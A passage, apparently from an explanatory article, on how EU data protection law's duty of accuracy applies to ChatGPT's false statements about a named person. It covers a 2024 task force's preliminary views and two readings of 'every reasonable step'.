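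Holmen may be unable to establish whether the false data remains in the model, but whether it does matters less to him than whether ChatGPT will repeat the accusation. OpenAI can test whether ChatGPT repeats it and block the claim if it returns.

In May 2024, a task force of European national data protection authorities published preliminary views on ChatGPT. It concluded that a company cannot justify breaking the regulation by pointing to technical impossibility, and that warning users about unreliable output is useful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. Read strictly, that duty could forbid any model that sometimes states falsehoods about people. The regulation's words "every reasonable step" allow a milder reading, under which a company that cannot correct a person's birthday inside its model must at least stop its assistant from stating the wrong one.
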